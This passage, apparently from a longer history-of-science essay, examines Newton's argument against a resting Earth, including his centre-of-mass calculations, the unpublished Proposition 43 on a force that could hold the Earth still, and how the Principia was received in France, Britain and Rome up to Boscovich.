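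The Sun is 389.2 times as far away as the Moon. If both orbited the Earth, the harmonic rule would give the Sun a period of 389.2 × √389.2 months, which is about 7,680 months or 574 years, instead of the observed one year. The square of the predicted period is about 330,000 times the square of the observed one, exactly the factor that Newton's method gives for the ratio of the Sun's mass to the Earth's.

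Elsewhere the rule held closely. Cassini's measured distances for five moons of Saturn agree to within three per cent with the distances Newton calculated from their periods. The agreement is closer still for the five planets and for Jupiter's moons. A Tychonist would have to say that the rule holds round the Sun, Jupiter and Saturn but fails by a factor of hundreds of thousands round the Earth, the one body he believes to be at rest.

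A defender of Tycho could reply that the Earth's gravity holds the Moon and something else carries the Sun. The harmonic rule allows this, but he would have to give up the most natural physical reading of his own system, in which the Earth's gravity holds the Sun in orbit. He would also need a second force, about which nothing was known except that Tycho's system required it. This version of the argument does not use Newton's third law, so Cotes's objection does not apply to it. However, it proves only that the Earth's ordinary attraction does not keep the Sun in a yearly orbit, not that the Earth moves.

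### Propositions 11 and 12

Newton needed the third law to finish the argument. By Corollary 4 of the laws of motion, the centre of mass of the Sun, the Earth and the planets is either at rest or moving at constant speed in a straight line. In Proposition 11 he concluded that it is at rest, using the hypothesis that the centre of the world does not move. Copernicans and Tychonists both accepted this hypothesis, but his argument for a Sun-centred system did not need it.

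In Proposition 12 Newton works out where the solar system's centre of mass is. A planet shifts it away from the Sun's centre by the planet's distance from the Sun multiplied by its share of their joint mass, so a light planet far out can shift it more than a heavier one close in. The Sun's radius, which is 1/215 of the Earth–Sun distance, is a convenient unit for these shifts.

Jupiter is about 1,118 solar radii from the Sun, and the Sun has 1,067 times Jupiter's mass. Their centre of mass is therefore 1,118/1,068, or 1.05, solar radii from the Sun's centre, just above the surface. Saturn is 2,051 solar radii away, and the Sun has 3,021 times Saturn's mass, so their centre of mass is 0.68 solar radii from the Sun's centre, inside the Sun.

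If all the planets stood in a line on one side of the Sun, these displacements would add up. Newton says that even then the distance between the Sun's centre and the common centre of gravity "would scarcely amount to one diameter of the sun". The next table gives this sum, calculated with the masses of Jupiter and Saturn from each edition.

| | Sun's mass in Jupiter masses | Sun's mass in Saturn masses | Greatest distance of the centre of mass from the Sun's centre, in solar diameters |
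|---|---|---|---|
| 1687 | 1,100 | 2,360 | 0.94 |
| 1713 | 1,033 | 2,411 | 0.97 |
| 1726 | 1,067 | 3,021 | 0.86 |
| Modern, for the same planets | 1,047 | 3,498 | 0.83 |

(Uranus and Neptune, which nobody had yet discovered, raise the modern figure to about 1.08.)

The Earth has little effect on the position of the centre of mass. If the Sun and the Earth were the only two bodies, their centre of mass would be about 450 kilometres from the centre of the Sun, whose radius is 696,000 kilometres. In a scale model with a Sun one metre across, the Sun's centre would move in a circle with a radius of a third of a millimetre, and the Earth would move in a circle with a radius of about 107 metres.

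The result does not depend much on the solar parallax either. Jupiter and Saturn cause almost all of the displacement, and Newton could compare their masses and distances with the Sun's without knowing how far away the Sun is. The eightfold increase in the Sun–Earth mass ratio between 1687 and 1713 therefore left Proposition 12 almost unchanged.

Newton could not find the masses of Mercury, Venus and Mars in this way, because they had no known moons. He expected smaller planets, and those nearer the Sun, to be denser, but that was a guess from three examples. The missing masses make little difference to the centre of mass. If each of the three planets were as heavy as Saturn, together they would add less than a fifth of a solar radius to its distance from the Sun's centre, and the total would still be under one solar diameter.

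The Moon also has no satellite, so Newton estimated its mass from the tides, by comparing the Moon's effect on the sea with the Sun's. *Newton’s two ‘Moon-tests’* (1991) puts the error at 200 per cent in the first edition and 100 per cent in the second. His figure for Jupiter's mass, which he found from a satellite's orbit, was much more accurate, within about five per cent of the modern value in all three editions.

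In Proposition 12, Newton describes the Sun as in "perpetual motion", moved in every direction as the planets change places. In the corollary he considers what should be called the centre of the world. He says that if it were the body that attracts the others most, it should be the Sun. But because the Sun moves, he chooses the centre of mass instead. Copernicus's placement of the Sun at the centre was correct to within about the Sun's width.

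In the next proposition Newton wrote that, having first inferred the forces from the observed motions, he could now deduce the motions of the heavens from those forces "*a priori*". He had used the same expression in his 1685 manuscript, and its use here fits DiSalle's reading of that manuscript.

### The missing shift of the stars

This holds only if nothing outside the system pulls on it strongly. A large pull from one side would accelerate the centre of mass, and a pull that differed from planet to planet would disturb the orbits. The stars were the obvious possible sources of such a pull, and Newton dealt with them in Proposition 14, using the absence of a measured stellar parallax in his argument.

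Newton's proposition is that the orbits of the planets keep their orientation, apart from small changes that the planets cause in one another. The point of each orbit farthest from the Sun stays in the same direction, and so does the line where the plane of one orbit cuts another. Newton infers that the stars are at rest, since they keep the same positions relative to these points and lines. Because the Earth's yearly motion produces no perceptible parallax in the stars, he concludes that they are immensely distant and that their attraction can have no perceptible effect on the planets. He adds that the attractions of stars scattered in every direction would largely cancel.

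Tycho had used the missing shift as a reason to doubt that the Earth moves. Newton used it as a measure of the distance of the stars, and so as evidence that he could treat the Sun and planets as a system on their own. As an argument against Tycho this would be circular, because no parallax implies great distance only if the Earth is moving. But by Proposition 14 Newton had already argued for the Earth's motion on other grounds. (How much a missing observation should count against a theory is a general question, and philosophers have since treated it in terms of probability.)

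Newton could estimate the distance of the stars without parallax, by comparing their brightness with the Sun's. He described the method in the "System of the World", his popular draft of 1685. James Gregory had published the idea in 1668. The Sun is far too bright to compare with a star directly, so Newton used Saturn as an intermediary, because a planet shines with a known fraction of the Sun's light.

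1. From the Sun, Saturn's disc would appear about 18 seconds of arc wide. A disc of that size catches about one part in 2,100 million of all the light the Sun gives off.
2. Newton supposed that Saturn reflects a quarter of the light it catches. It sends that light out from its sunlit half only, so he compared it with the light from one half of the Sun. The fraction is then about one part in 4,200 million.
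3. Light weakens with the square of the distance. The square root of 4,200 million is about 65,000, so the Sun would look as bright as Saturn does, without its ring, if it were 65,000 times as far away as Saturn.
4. Saturn is somewhat brighter than a star of the first magnitude, the brightest class. Newton therefore rounded the number up, and put a first-magnitude star at about 100,000 times Saturn's distance.

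That is about 950,000 times the distance of the Sun. A star that far away would have a parallax of 206,265/950,000, or 0.22 seconds of arc, and its full yearly swing would be about 0.43 seconds. Neither Tycho's instruments nor Hooke's telescope could have shown a shift that small.

The estimate assumes that stars are bodies like the Sun and give off about as much light. A Tychonist who put the stars on a sphere not far beyond Saturn would deny this, and stars in fact differ enormously in how much light they give off. The figure for how much light Saturn reflects was also a guess, but an error in it has a limited effect because the distance depends on the figure's square root. If Saturn reflected half the light instead of a quarter, the parallax would rise only from 0.22 to 0.31 seconds.

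Other estimates of distance from brightness were much smaller. Gregory put Sirius, the brightest star, about 83,000 times as far away as the Sun, and Huygens, in a book of 1698, put it less than 28,000 times as far. Their figures imply parallaxes of about 2.5 and 7.5 seconds of arc. Even the larger was about the size of the errors in the best instruments of the time. The three men's estimates, all based on rough versions of the same idea, differed by a factor of more than thirty, but each man had reason to expect that nobody would yet have seen the shift reliably.

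Newton's was the closest of the three to the modern value for Sirius, 0.38 seconds. But he left the calculation out of the *Principia*, and readers did not see it until the draft was printed after his death.

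## About 1690: The extra force that would keep the Earth at rest

Newton's theorem about the centre of mass holds only if nothing outside the planetary system acts on it. In Proposition 14 he argued that the stars are too far away to disturb the planets. But a force can act on a whole system without disturbing anything inside it. Newton had described this kind of force in Corollary 6 to his laws of motion. Probably a few years after the *Principia* appeared, he worked out how such a force could keep the Earth at rest.

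### Corollary 6

According to Corollary 6, if forces give bodies moving in any way among themselves the same acceleration in the same direction, the bodies go on moving among themselves exactly as they would have without those forces.

Suppose two balls are floating towards each other inside a falling lift, starting 10 metres apart. After one second each ball has fallen 4.9 metres and the gap is 9 metres. After two seconds each has fallen 19.6 metres and the gap is 8 metres. The gap shrinks just as it would in empty space, so someone who saw only the balls could not tell that they were falling. Newton's proof is that equal accelerations add the same velocity to every body, so the differences between their velocities do not change. The shared acceleration may grow, weaken or change direction, as long as it is the same for every body at each moment.

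Newton needed this result for Jupiter's moons, which the Sun accelerates almost exactly as it does Jupiter. According to Smith, the Sun's pull varies across Callisto's orbit by up to half a per cent in strength and 0.14 degrees in direction. Newton treated this variation as small enough to ignore.

In his 1685 draft Newton had set aside a shared force of this kind because it would have no visible effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Space and Time* explains, Corollary 6 meant that he could correctly work out the forces inside the planetary system even if the whole system were falling towards some unknown mass.

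### Proposition 43

The *Principia* of 1687 ends with Proposition 42, on comets. Newton drafted a Proposition 43 to follow it on the last page, but never published it. It gives the conditions under which the Earth could rest at the centre of the system. Universal gravitation would still have to act, along with a further force on all bodies in proportion to their mass. This force would act along lines parallel to the line from the Sun to the Earth, and give each body an acceleration equal and opposite to the Earth's acceleration towards the Sun. Newton wrote, in Smith's translation, that the Earth "can truly remain in equilibrium between these two forces", and that the other bodies can move round it as in the Tychonic system.

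In this example, the Sun, Venus, the Earth, Mars and Jupiter are in a straight line, with all four planets on the same side of the Sun. The unit in the table is the Earth's acceleration towards the Sun. A minus sign means towards the Sun, and a plus sign means away from it. The table leaves out the small pulls of the planets.

| | Acceleration from gravity | Added by the extra force | Total | Total minus the Sun's total |
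|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Venus | −1.91 | +1 | −0.91 | −1.91 |
| Earth | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mars | −0.43 | +1 | +0.57 | −0.43 |
| Jupiter | −0.04 | +1 | +0.96 | −0.04 |

1. The Earth's two accelerations cancel, so if it starts at rest it stays at rest.
2. The Sun accelerates towards the Earth by 1 unit, which is just what it needs to stay on a yearly circle round the Earth.
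3. Every planet receives the same extra acceleration as the Sun. Compared with the Sun, each therefore accelerates exactly as it did under gravity alone, as the first and last columns show, and it goes on circling the Sun.
4. The line from the Sun to the Earth turns during the year, and the force turns with it, so the same reasoning applies every day.

The Earth can start at rest because, by Corollary 5, we may subtract one steady velocity from every body without changing anything among them.

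Converting the Copernican map into the Tychonic one gives every body an extra acceleration that no pull within the system explains. Proposition 43 supplies a force to explain it. The distances and directions between the bodies stay the same, and so do the masses Newton calculated from the orbits. The centre of mass is still in or near the Sun, but the two now go round the Earth together once a year.

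Nothing on the Earth would reveal the force either. Smith once thought that the tides or the slow wobble of the Earth's axis might, until Howard Stein persuaded him otherwise. Both effects occur because the Sun and Moon pull some parts of the Earth more strongly than others, whereas the extra force would accelerate all the rock and seawater equally.

If the force acts only on the Sun, the planets and the comets, then the Earth and the stars are both at rest and there should be no stellar parallax. Finding the parallax that astronomers had wanted to measure since Tycho's time would therefore refute this version, along with Tycho's own system, in which the stars are at rest. But a Tychonist could let the force act on the stars too. They would then move round a yearly circle with the Sun, and an observer on a resting Earth would see the same parallax that Copernicans expect. Smith notes that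 for this reason neither Bessel's parallax nor the aberration of starlight, a different yearly shift that James Bradley discovered soon after Newton's death, could rule out the force completely.

### A force with no known source

By the third law, something must receive the reaction to this force, and nobody knew of a body that did. The force would also have to turn through a full circle in 365¼ days, at a slightly uneven rate, and vary in strength by more than 6 per cent over the year as the distance between the Earth and the Sun changed. The Sun's pull on the Earth varies in these ways because it depends on where the two bodies are. The extra force would have to match these changes exactly, without any known connection to either body.

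Smith considers whether an invisible mass far away could be the source. He estimates that it would have to be almost 4,000 times as far away as the Sun and have the mass of about 60 billion Suns. This distance seems much too small. A pull from there would be uniform across Saturn's orbit to within half a per cent, about as uniform as the Sun's pull across Callisto's. But half a per cent of the extra force is 0.005 in the units of the table, nearly half the acceleration of 0.011 that the Sun gives Saturn, and astronomers could not have missed so large a disturbance. For Saturn's orbit to be disturbed as little as Callisto's, the source would have to be more than ten thousand times farther away than Smith's estimate. Wherever it was, its direction would have to turn with the line from the Sun to the Earth, year after year.

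### The manuscript and Huygens's two balls

The proposition is on a single sheet, folio 341 of the manuscript Add. 3965, among further notes on comets. The sheet belongs to Cambridge University Library's *Miscellaneous additions and corrections to the first edition of Principia*, a group of papers that the catalogue dates to between about 1688 and about 1713. The historian Bernard Cohen, who told Smith about the sheet, could not date it more closely. Smith first discussed it in public in about 2012.

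Smith dates the proposition to the early 1690s, mainly because it looks like a response to Christiaan Huygens, who met Newton in the summer of 1689. The date also fits the library's description of Newton's *Papers connected with the Principia*, according to which Newton was planning revisions by then, although he did not begin work on the second edition until after 1709.

In the *Principia* Newton had described two balls joined by a cord and circling their common centre of mass. An observer who saw only the balls and some distant bodies could not tell from the changing positions whether the balls or the distant bodies were turning. But the cord would be tight only if the balls were truly turning, and its tension would show how fast.

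Huygens replied in his notebook that the tension does not show how each ball is moving. Suppose each ball has a mass of 1 kilogram, the cord is 2 metres long, and someone pushes the balls in opposite directions at 1 metre per second. They circle the middle of the cord, and the tension is 1 newton. If someone instead pushes only one ball, at 2 metres per second, the balls turn about each other at the same rate and the tension is again 1 newton, but the middle of the cord moves off at 1 metre per second.

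This example needs only Corollary 5, because the two cases differ by a steady velocity. Smith goes further and says that the tension would be the same if one ball were held still and the other circled it, but that depends on what holds the ball. A nail through one ball would double the tension, to 2 newtons. The tension would stay at 1 newton only if a force accelerated both balls equally and cancelled the cord's pull on one of them. This is Proposition 43 on a small scale, with the cord in place of gravity and the balls in place of the Sun and the Earth.

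In May 1694 Huygens told Leibniz that he was sure all motion is relative and was eager to see whether Newton would retract his argument in the next edition. Newton kept the two-ball argument in every edition. Smith infers that Huygens had already put the objection to Newton in person. That is plausible, but the link with Proposition 43, and therefore the date, is conjecture.

### Absolute space

Newton's example was part of his account of true motion. He held that a body truly moves when it changes its place in *absolute space*, which stays the same and does not move, whatever the bodies in it do. We can't see absolute space, so we measure from something we treat as fixed, such as the ground, a ship's cabin or the stars. Newton called a space we mark out this way a *relative space*.

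Newton wanted more than relative spaces because his first law refers to straight lines and steady speeds, which mean little unless we can compare where a body is now with where it was before. Descartes had defined a body's motion by its change of position among the bodies touching it. In an early manuscript, Newton objected that in a fluid those neighbours soon scatter. Nobody can then identify where the motion began, so it has no definite length or speed.

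Absolute space solved this problem, but it also implies that every body has a true speed, which Newton did not need and no experiment could find. As DiSalle points out in *Newton on the relativity of motion and the method of mathematical physics*, no argument in the *Principia* establishes the speed of any actual body through absolute space. Newton comes nearest to doing so with his hypothesis that the centre of the system of the world is at rest. In 1687 he listed it with his other starting points at the head of Book 3. In 1713 he moved it to just before Proposition 11, the only argument that needed it, and added, "Let us see what will follow from this." Biener (2020) notes that how firmly Newton believed the hypothesis is still in dispute.

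George Berkeley accepted Newton's theorems but rejected absolute space. He argued in 1721 that we cannot know the absolute motion of any body, because we have no mark by which to tell whether "the entire frame of things" is at rest or moving steadily in a straight line. His larger purpose was to show that even Newton's success did not support belief in a material world outside the mind, but a reader can reject that philosophy and still accept the criticism. Later physicists dropped absolute rest and kept the distinction between steady and accelerated motion. They measure motion relative to any one of a family of *inertial frames*, viewpoints that move steadily relative to one another and in which Newton's laws hold.

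Leibniz went further than Berkeley. In 1689 he held that motion is relative, and that the Copernican hypothesis is only the most intelligible way of describing it. He could change from Copernicus's description to Tycho's without adding anything to the world. To make the same change in Proposition 43, Newton had to add a force, which either exists or does not, even if we cannot find out. The proposition therefore does not concede that Leibniz was right, although it may appear to.

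Leibniz's own physics also fits badly with his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he believed each body truly has a certain amount of motion, or force, which depends on its speed. If so, there must be a fact about how fast the Earth is moving.

### Did Newton answer the old question?

Smith does not know why Newton left Proposition 43 out of the second edition. By 1713 Newton and Leibniz were quarrelling over who had invented the calculus, and Newton may not have wanted to publish anything that looked like a concession. Smith thinks the best reason for leaving it out is that it does not contradict Propositions 11 and 12. Those propositions rest on Corollary 4, which excludes forces from outside the system. Newton had shown where the centre of mass lies and how it moves if no such forces act, and Proposition 43 describes what could happen if an outside force does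 act.

This defence succeeds, but it weakens the conclusion that people usually draw from the *Principia*. The argument proves only that the Earth moves unless some outside force holds it still. Newton's appeal in Proposition 14 to the steady directions of the planets' orbits does not rule out such a force, since an equal acceleration of all the bodies would not change those orbits.

In the book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher William Harper argues that Newton solved the problem by fixing "the true motions of these bodies among themselves", whether or not the centre of the system is at rest. He says that Newton was clearly not endorsing the hypothesis that the centre is at rest. The reviewer objects that this does not match the historical Newton, who wrote that everyone accepted the hypothesis and said in his popular draft that the alternative, a steady motion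 of the whole system, was "hardly to be admitted". More importantly, people in the seventeenth century wanted to know whether the Earth truly moves or truly rests, and with the possible exception of Huygens, they recognised no third answer. Writers in Catholic countries had to be careful about which of the two they gave.

The reviewer is right about the question. Newton himself seems to have thought it had an answer. His manuscript *An Account of the Systeme of the World*, which simplifies the case against a resting Earth, includes the heading "Accurate skill in geometry and Mechanicks required to decide the Question".

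But Harper's reading is stronger than the reviewer allows. We do not have to know the speed of the whole system to conclude that the Earth truly moves. If the Earth's yearly acceleration is real, its velocity is always changing, and no steady drift of the system could cancel that velocity for more than a moment. Newton could therefore conclude that the Earth moves without the hypothesis that the centre of the system is at rest, but he still had to assume that no force like the one in Proposition 43 is at work.

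### Whether the solar system is accelerating

The philosopher Saunders (2016), in *Rethinking Newton's Principia*, doubts that Newton could justify any claim about the system's true acceleration. Gravity cannot be screened off, so the stars must pull on the Sun and planets. Newton had dismissed that pull because the stars are distant and lie in every direction. Saunders replies that distance alone does not make the pull negligible. Each star's pull falls with the square of its distance, but if the stars are evenly spread, the number at a given distance grows with the square. The pulls from opposite directions also cancel, as Newton assumed, only if the Sun is at the centre of the stars.

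Suppose instead that stars fill an enormous ball evenly, and that we are at a distance R from its centre. The matter farther out has no net effect on us, and the matter closer in pulls as if it were all at the centre. The mass closer in grows as R³, while the pull of a given mass weakens as R², so our acceleration grows in proportion to R. If R were large enough, this acceleration would be greater than the Earth's acceleration towards the Sun.

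Saunders estimates that the stars of our own galaxy accelerate the Earth by at most 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second per second, about sixty million times less than the Sun does. For the outside pull to exceed the Sun's, the universe would have to be vastly larger than the part we can see. Saunders argues that Newton had no evidence to rule out such a universe, but that his astronomy worked anyway because, by Corollary 6, an outside pull that is nearly uniform across the planets' orbits does not change their motions relative to one another.

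Saunders concludes that Newton's physics needs only a frame that does not rotate, rather than an inertial frame. The frame may accelerate in any way. James Clerk Maxwell noted in 1878 that Corollary 6 makes acceleration relative in a sense. On Saunders's reading, an astronomer may use a non-rotating frame that moves with the Earth, and in that frame the Earth is at rest.

This gives a Tychonist only limited help. Rotation remains absolute, so the Earth still spins daily, which Tycho denied. The centre-of-mass frame also keeps an advantage, because in it every noticeable acceleration of the Sun or a planet comes from another body in the system. In the Earth's frame, all the bodies share an additional acceleration that none of them causes.

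### What a Tychonist could still believe

If universal gravitation and the third law are true, gravity alone cannot keep the Earth at rest while the Sun goes round it. Adding a force that moves only the Sun would not repair the Tychonic system. To carry the Sun round the Earth in a year, the force would have to accelerate it 27 times as much as Jupiter accelerates towards the Sun, and the Sun would leave Jupiter behind. The extra force must also act on every planet, moon and comet, in proportion to its mass. A Tychonist who adopts this force must therefore accept nearly everything in Book 3, including the Sun's enormous mass and the Earth's pull towards it.

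Schliesser's judgement that Newton "decisively settled" the status of the Copernican hypothesis is fair in the sense that Newton left no workable alternative based on known forces, but he did not prove a resting Earth impossible. The extra force is designed to have no observable effect, so no observation could ever decide between a resting Earth with that force and a moving Earth without it.

Newton's first rule of reasoning, to admit no more causes than we need, gives us a reason to leave the extra force out. The rule is persuasive here because the same method could keep any other planet at rest. Holding Jupiter still would take a force only a twenty-seventh as strong as the Earth's, with a direction that turns full circle in twelve years instead of one. The Earth and everything else would then move round Jupiter, and all the observations would be unchanged. A Tychonist therefore has no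 more evidence for a force that holds the Earth still than for one that holds Jupiter still.

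## 1687–1758: Who was persuaded, and of what

Newton never published Proposition 43, so readers of the *Principia* did not have to decide whether an unseen force holds the Earth still. They did have to decide about three claims, which Newton had joined together but which a reader could accept one at a time:

- The Earth goes round the Sun once a year.
- An inverse-square force holds the planets in their orbits.
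- All matter attracts all other matter.

A follower of Descartes could accept the first claim but not the other two. A Tychonist could accept the second for the five planets and for Jupiter's moons, and still believe that the Earth was at rest. The third claim is the strongest, because it implies the second and, together with the masses of the Sun and planets, gives Newton's argument for the first. Many astronomers had accepted a moving Earth before 1687, but universal attraction had little support in France for another half-century.

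### Huygens and Leibniz

Huygens was already a Copernican when he read the *Principia*, and Newton persuaded him of the second claim. Nauenberg (2015), in *The Reception of Newton's Principia*, reports that he accepted the inverse-square law. In his essay on the cause of gravity, published in 1690, Huygens also wrote that he was very pleased to see Newton calculate how heavy things would feel to the inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn. (By Newton's figures of 1726, a body would weigh 23 times as much at the Sun's surface as at the Earth's, a little more than twice as much on Jupiter, and about a fifth more on Saturn.)

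Huygens rejected the third claim partly because he disliked explaining weight by pulls across empty space, but he was also rejecting a law with measurable consequences. Both he and Newton treated the Earth as a spinning fluid that bulges at the equator. Newton assumed that every part of the Earth attracts every other part, so the bulge itself changes the pull. He calculated that the Earth's radius is greater at the equator than at the poles by one part in 229. Huygens left out this mutual attraction and got one part in 578. With the modern value for the Earth's size, these differences are about 28 and 11 kilometres.

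Newton was closer to Huygens on the cause of gravity than their dispute suggests. He told the clergyman Richard Bentley that it was a great "absurdity" to think gravity could act through a vacuum with nothing to convey it. He wrote that some agent must cause gravity, and he left his readers to consider whether it was material. But he would not give up the law of gravity because its cause was unknown. Schliesser reads part of Newton's third rule of reasoning as a dig at Huygens for doubting that all bodies could attract one another.

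The philosopher John Locke was not a mathematician, so he asked Huygens whether the propositions in Newton's *Principia* were sound. Huygens did not believe the book's main conclusion, but he assured Locke that the propositions were sound, and Locke came to trust the book on his word.

In 1689 Leibniz published an essay on the causes of the heavenly motions, in which a vortex carries the planets round the Sun. He said that he had read only a review of Newton's book. Nauenberg notes that scholars have since found Leibniz's own copy, full of his marginal notes, and manuscripts that show he prepared the essay from it. Leibniz did add something that is not in Newton, an equation for how a planet's distance *r* from the Sun changes. In modern notation,

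acceleration along the line to the Sun = h²/r³ − μ/r².

Here *h* is twice the area the line sweeps per unit of time, and *μ* measures the strength of the Sun's pull. The first term is the outward tendency of an orbiting body, and the second is an inverse-square pull. They balance when r = h²/μ. At twice that distance, the outward term is an eighth as large but the pull is still a quarter as large, so the planet accelerates inward. At half that distance, the outward term is larger than the pull, so the planet accelerates outward. The planet therefore moves in and out as it orbits, and its path is an ellipse.

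Leibniz had the right law for the pull, but he attributed the area law to the whirling fluid, and a single vortex cannot produce both the area law and the harmonic rule. By the area law, a planet's speed across the line to the Sun is inversely proportional to its distance. If one fluid moved this way at every distance, a planet's period would grow with the square of its distance, and Saturn would take 91 years to go round instead of 29½.

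Iliffe (2025) says in *French Newtonianism* that Huygens and Leibniz both found attraction philosophically offensive, but also thought Descartes' own vortices incompatible with Kepler's laws. (Leibniz was the first to single out three of Kepler's rules as laws, and Schliesser suggests that he may have wanted to raise Kepler's reputation at Newton's expense.) By 1690, two of the best mathematicians on the Continent had accepted Newton's inverse-square law but rejected his universal attraction, and neither had changed his mind about whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

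### France keeps the vortices

The anonymous reviewer in the *Journal des Sçavans*, the leading French learned journal, praised the *Principia* as the work of a geometer rather than a physicist. The reviewer wrote that Newton had described motions in the abstract and now had to account for the real ones just as precisely. To French readers, attraction seemed a return to the medieval philosophers, who had explained things by naming a hidden quality, and they thought a natural philosopher should supply a mechanism. Some also doubted that nature is exact enough for mathematics to describe. The Jesuit Louis-Bertrand Castel admired Newton's geometry but complained that Newton had given mathematical explanations where physical ones belonged.

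The philosopher Nicolas Malebranche and the mathematicians around him were more receptive. They disdained attraction but thought that Newton's way of treating nature through measurable forces was worth pursuing. The most capable of them, Pierre Varignon, first read the *Principia* in 1688 and spent much of the next two decades working its results into a science of motion written in Leibniz's notation. He later told Newton that he had covered the margins of his copy with notes. Evidently a reader could master the book and use it regularly without believing that the Sun pulls the Earth.

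National feeling played some part in this, as Iliffe allows, but it cannot explain everything, because most French scholars had accepted Newton's theory of light and colours by the early 1720s. Pierre Rémond de Montmort, another member of Malebranche's circle, came to London in 1715 and watched a demonstrator repeat Newton's prism experiments at the Royal Society. The experiments convinced him and his two companions. French scholars accepted the theory when someone could show them the effect in a darkened room, but nobody could show them an attraction between the Sun and the Earth in the same way.

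The Cartesians also had an answer to Newton's main argument against them. At the end of Book 2, Newton had tried to prove that planets in a vortex could not obey the area law and the harmonic rule. The Swiss mathematician Johann Bernoulli objected that the proof depended on Newton's assumptions about friction in the fluid, which Nauenberg agrees were somewhat arbitrary. His objection was a fair defence of vortices in general, but it did not describe a vortex that gave the right orbits.

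French opinion shifted towards Newton in the 1730s. Pierre Louis de Maupertuis, a mathematician in the French Academy of Sciences, compared Descartes's system with Newton's in a book of 1732 and sided with Newton. He argued that Newton's mathematics was better and that the Cartesians had no advantage in clarity, because a push is no easier to understand than an attraction. Voltaire made the same comparison for a much larger public in 1734, writing that the Earth is shaped like a melon in Paris and flattened on two sides in London. From the late 1730s, after an expedition to Lapland had measured the Earth's shape, French scientists were increasingly willing to accept attraction and leave its cause for later. Iliffe finds little serious opposition to the inverse-square law in France by 1744, though mathematicians argued into the 1750s over whether it was exact and universal.

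Voltaire contrasted London and Paris on the cause of motion and the shape of the Earth. Both sides already accepted that the Earth moves, because the Cartesians had always placed the Sun at the centre. When the Cartesians gave up the vortices, they kept the same arrangement of planets.

### Gregory, Keill and Maclaurin

In Britain, Newton's supporters wrote the textbooks. David Gregory, a Scottish mathematician, had lectured on Descartes' vortices at Edinburgh before becoming professor of astronomy at Oxford in 1691. According to Ashman's *The Reception of Isaac Newton in the Scottish Enlightenment* (2023), Gregory taught gravitation there to disprove the vortices and every other rival system of the planets, which would include Tycho's. The statutes of his chair still required him to explain the whole of Ptolemy's astronomy, bringing in Copernicus and other modern writers where relevant.

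Gregory published his course in 1702 as a Latin textbook, which runs to nearly 900 pages in English translation. Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, says it was designed as a full exposition of Newton's doctrines. Gregory covered the Sun-centred system and its forces in the first book. He waited until the second to teach the traditional terms for the sky as it looks from an Earth that seems to be at rest, because he feared that the reverse order would confuse students.

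Gregory criticised Kepler, Descartes and Leibniz in a section on the causes that "the philosophers" had given for the planets' motions. He objected that Leibniz needed a separate vortex for each planet, and asked why so able a man did not simply accept the law of gravity. All three had put the Sun at the centre, so by 1702 the physical theories that Gregory thought worth refuting at length were those of other Copernicans.

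John Keill, a former student of Gregory's, lectured on physics at Oxford and became professor of astronomy there in 1712. In his physics lectures he argued that Descartes' fluid would have to circle faster than the Earth turns, and would then drive bodies away from the Earth instead of towards it. He told students that they need not know whether weight is innate in matter or comes from a fluid, provided they could show that it exists and calculate its effects. In his astronomy lectures of 1718 he did not mention Descartes. Ashman takes this as a sign that Keill no longer saw vortices as a threat, at least among his own audience. By then Keill had come to describe gravitation as God's direct action in nature, so Newton's followers did not agree on what the third claim meant.

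Lecturers at Edinburgh used these books until at least the 1740s, and undergraduates at Cambridge routinely studied them by the 1730s. A Leiden firm reprinted both sets of lectures in 1725 as Keill's *Introductiones ad veram physicam et veram astronomiam*, and Keill's *An introduction to the true astronomy* reached its second English edition in 1730.

Colin Maclaurin, professor of mathematics at Edinburgh, gave the argument against a resting Earth in plain English in *An Account of Sir Isaac Newton's Philosophical Discoveries, in Four Books*, published in 1748, two years after his death. He starts with the masses. Mercury is about 140 times as far from the Sun as the Moon is from the Earth, but takes only a little more than three times as long to go round. A satellite of the Earth at that distance would move far more slowly. (By the harmonic rule it would take 140 × √140 months, or about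 124 years, while Mercury takes 88 days.) The Sun must therefore attract much more strongly than the Earth and contain vastly more matter. A Tychonist could accept every observation used here, as with Newton's own calculation of the masses.

Maclaurin then asks what rests at the centre. He says the Pythagoreans put the Sun there, while the followers of Aristotle and Ptolemy put the Earth. He gives Newton's answer, that mutual gravitation leaves only the centre of mass at rest. That centre is, he says, the point where all the matter of the system would collect if the planets lost their forward motion and fell together.

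To illustrate this, Maclaurin imagines a power strong enough to throw a mountain off the Earth. The power would push the rest of the Earth the other way with equal force, and both parts would then go round their common centre of mass. The example explains the third law well, but it does not answer Cotes's objection about the invisible hand, because whatever throws the mountain pushes directly on both parts.

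Maclaurin repeats Newton's result that the solar system's centre of gravity is always in or near the Sun. Astronomers may therefore treat the Sun as the centre, just as we treat the Earth as steady although every stone we throw disturbs it slightly. Maclaurin names Ptolemy's followers here and not Tycho, but the argument applies equally to Tycho's system because it rules out a resting Earth, whatever the other planets circle.

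The people who paid for the book in advance included the Princess of Wales, the Archbishop of Canterbury, surgeons, Glasgow merchants and many parish ministers. In Britain in 1748, a churchman could safely support a book teaching that the Earth moves.

### Rome

Churchmen in Rome had to be more careful when they wrote about Newton. Thomas Le Seur and François Jacquier, whose notes supply the missing steps in Newton's calculation of Jupiter's mass, were friars at a monastery there. They began their edition of the *Principia* in the mid-1730s, and it appeared in Geneva between 1739 and 1742. Jean Louis Calandrini, a professor in that Protestant city, directed the work and added the more advanced notes.

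At the front of the third volume, which contains Newton's Book 3, the two friars printed a "Declaration". They acknowledged the Church's decrees against the motion of the Earth, and said that they had been forced to adopt the "hypothesis" of a moving Earth to explain Newton's theory, which they then explained in full. The Declaration shows that they thought nobody could expound Newton's account of the planets with the Earth at rest, though it is little evidence of what they believed themselves.

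The Jesuits' college in Rome, the Collegium Romanum, was still requiring its teachers to reject the Earth's motion at that time. The best-documented case is that of Roger Boscovich, a mathematician from Dubrovnik who taught there. Krajnović (2015), in *Understand assumptions and know uncertainties*, follows him through the dissertations that he wrote for his students to defend in public:

- In 1738 he took a French theory of the northern lights and removed the Earth's motion from it.
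- In 1739 he argued that measurements were too uncertain to show the Earth's shape, and so could not show that it spins. A pendulum swings more slowly near the equator than in Paris, but he suggested that this might happen because warm ground and sea water are less dense than cold ground and mountains.
- In 1742 he defended a modified version of Tycho's system, in which the stars as well as the planets follow the Sun round a resting Earth.

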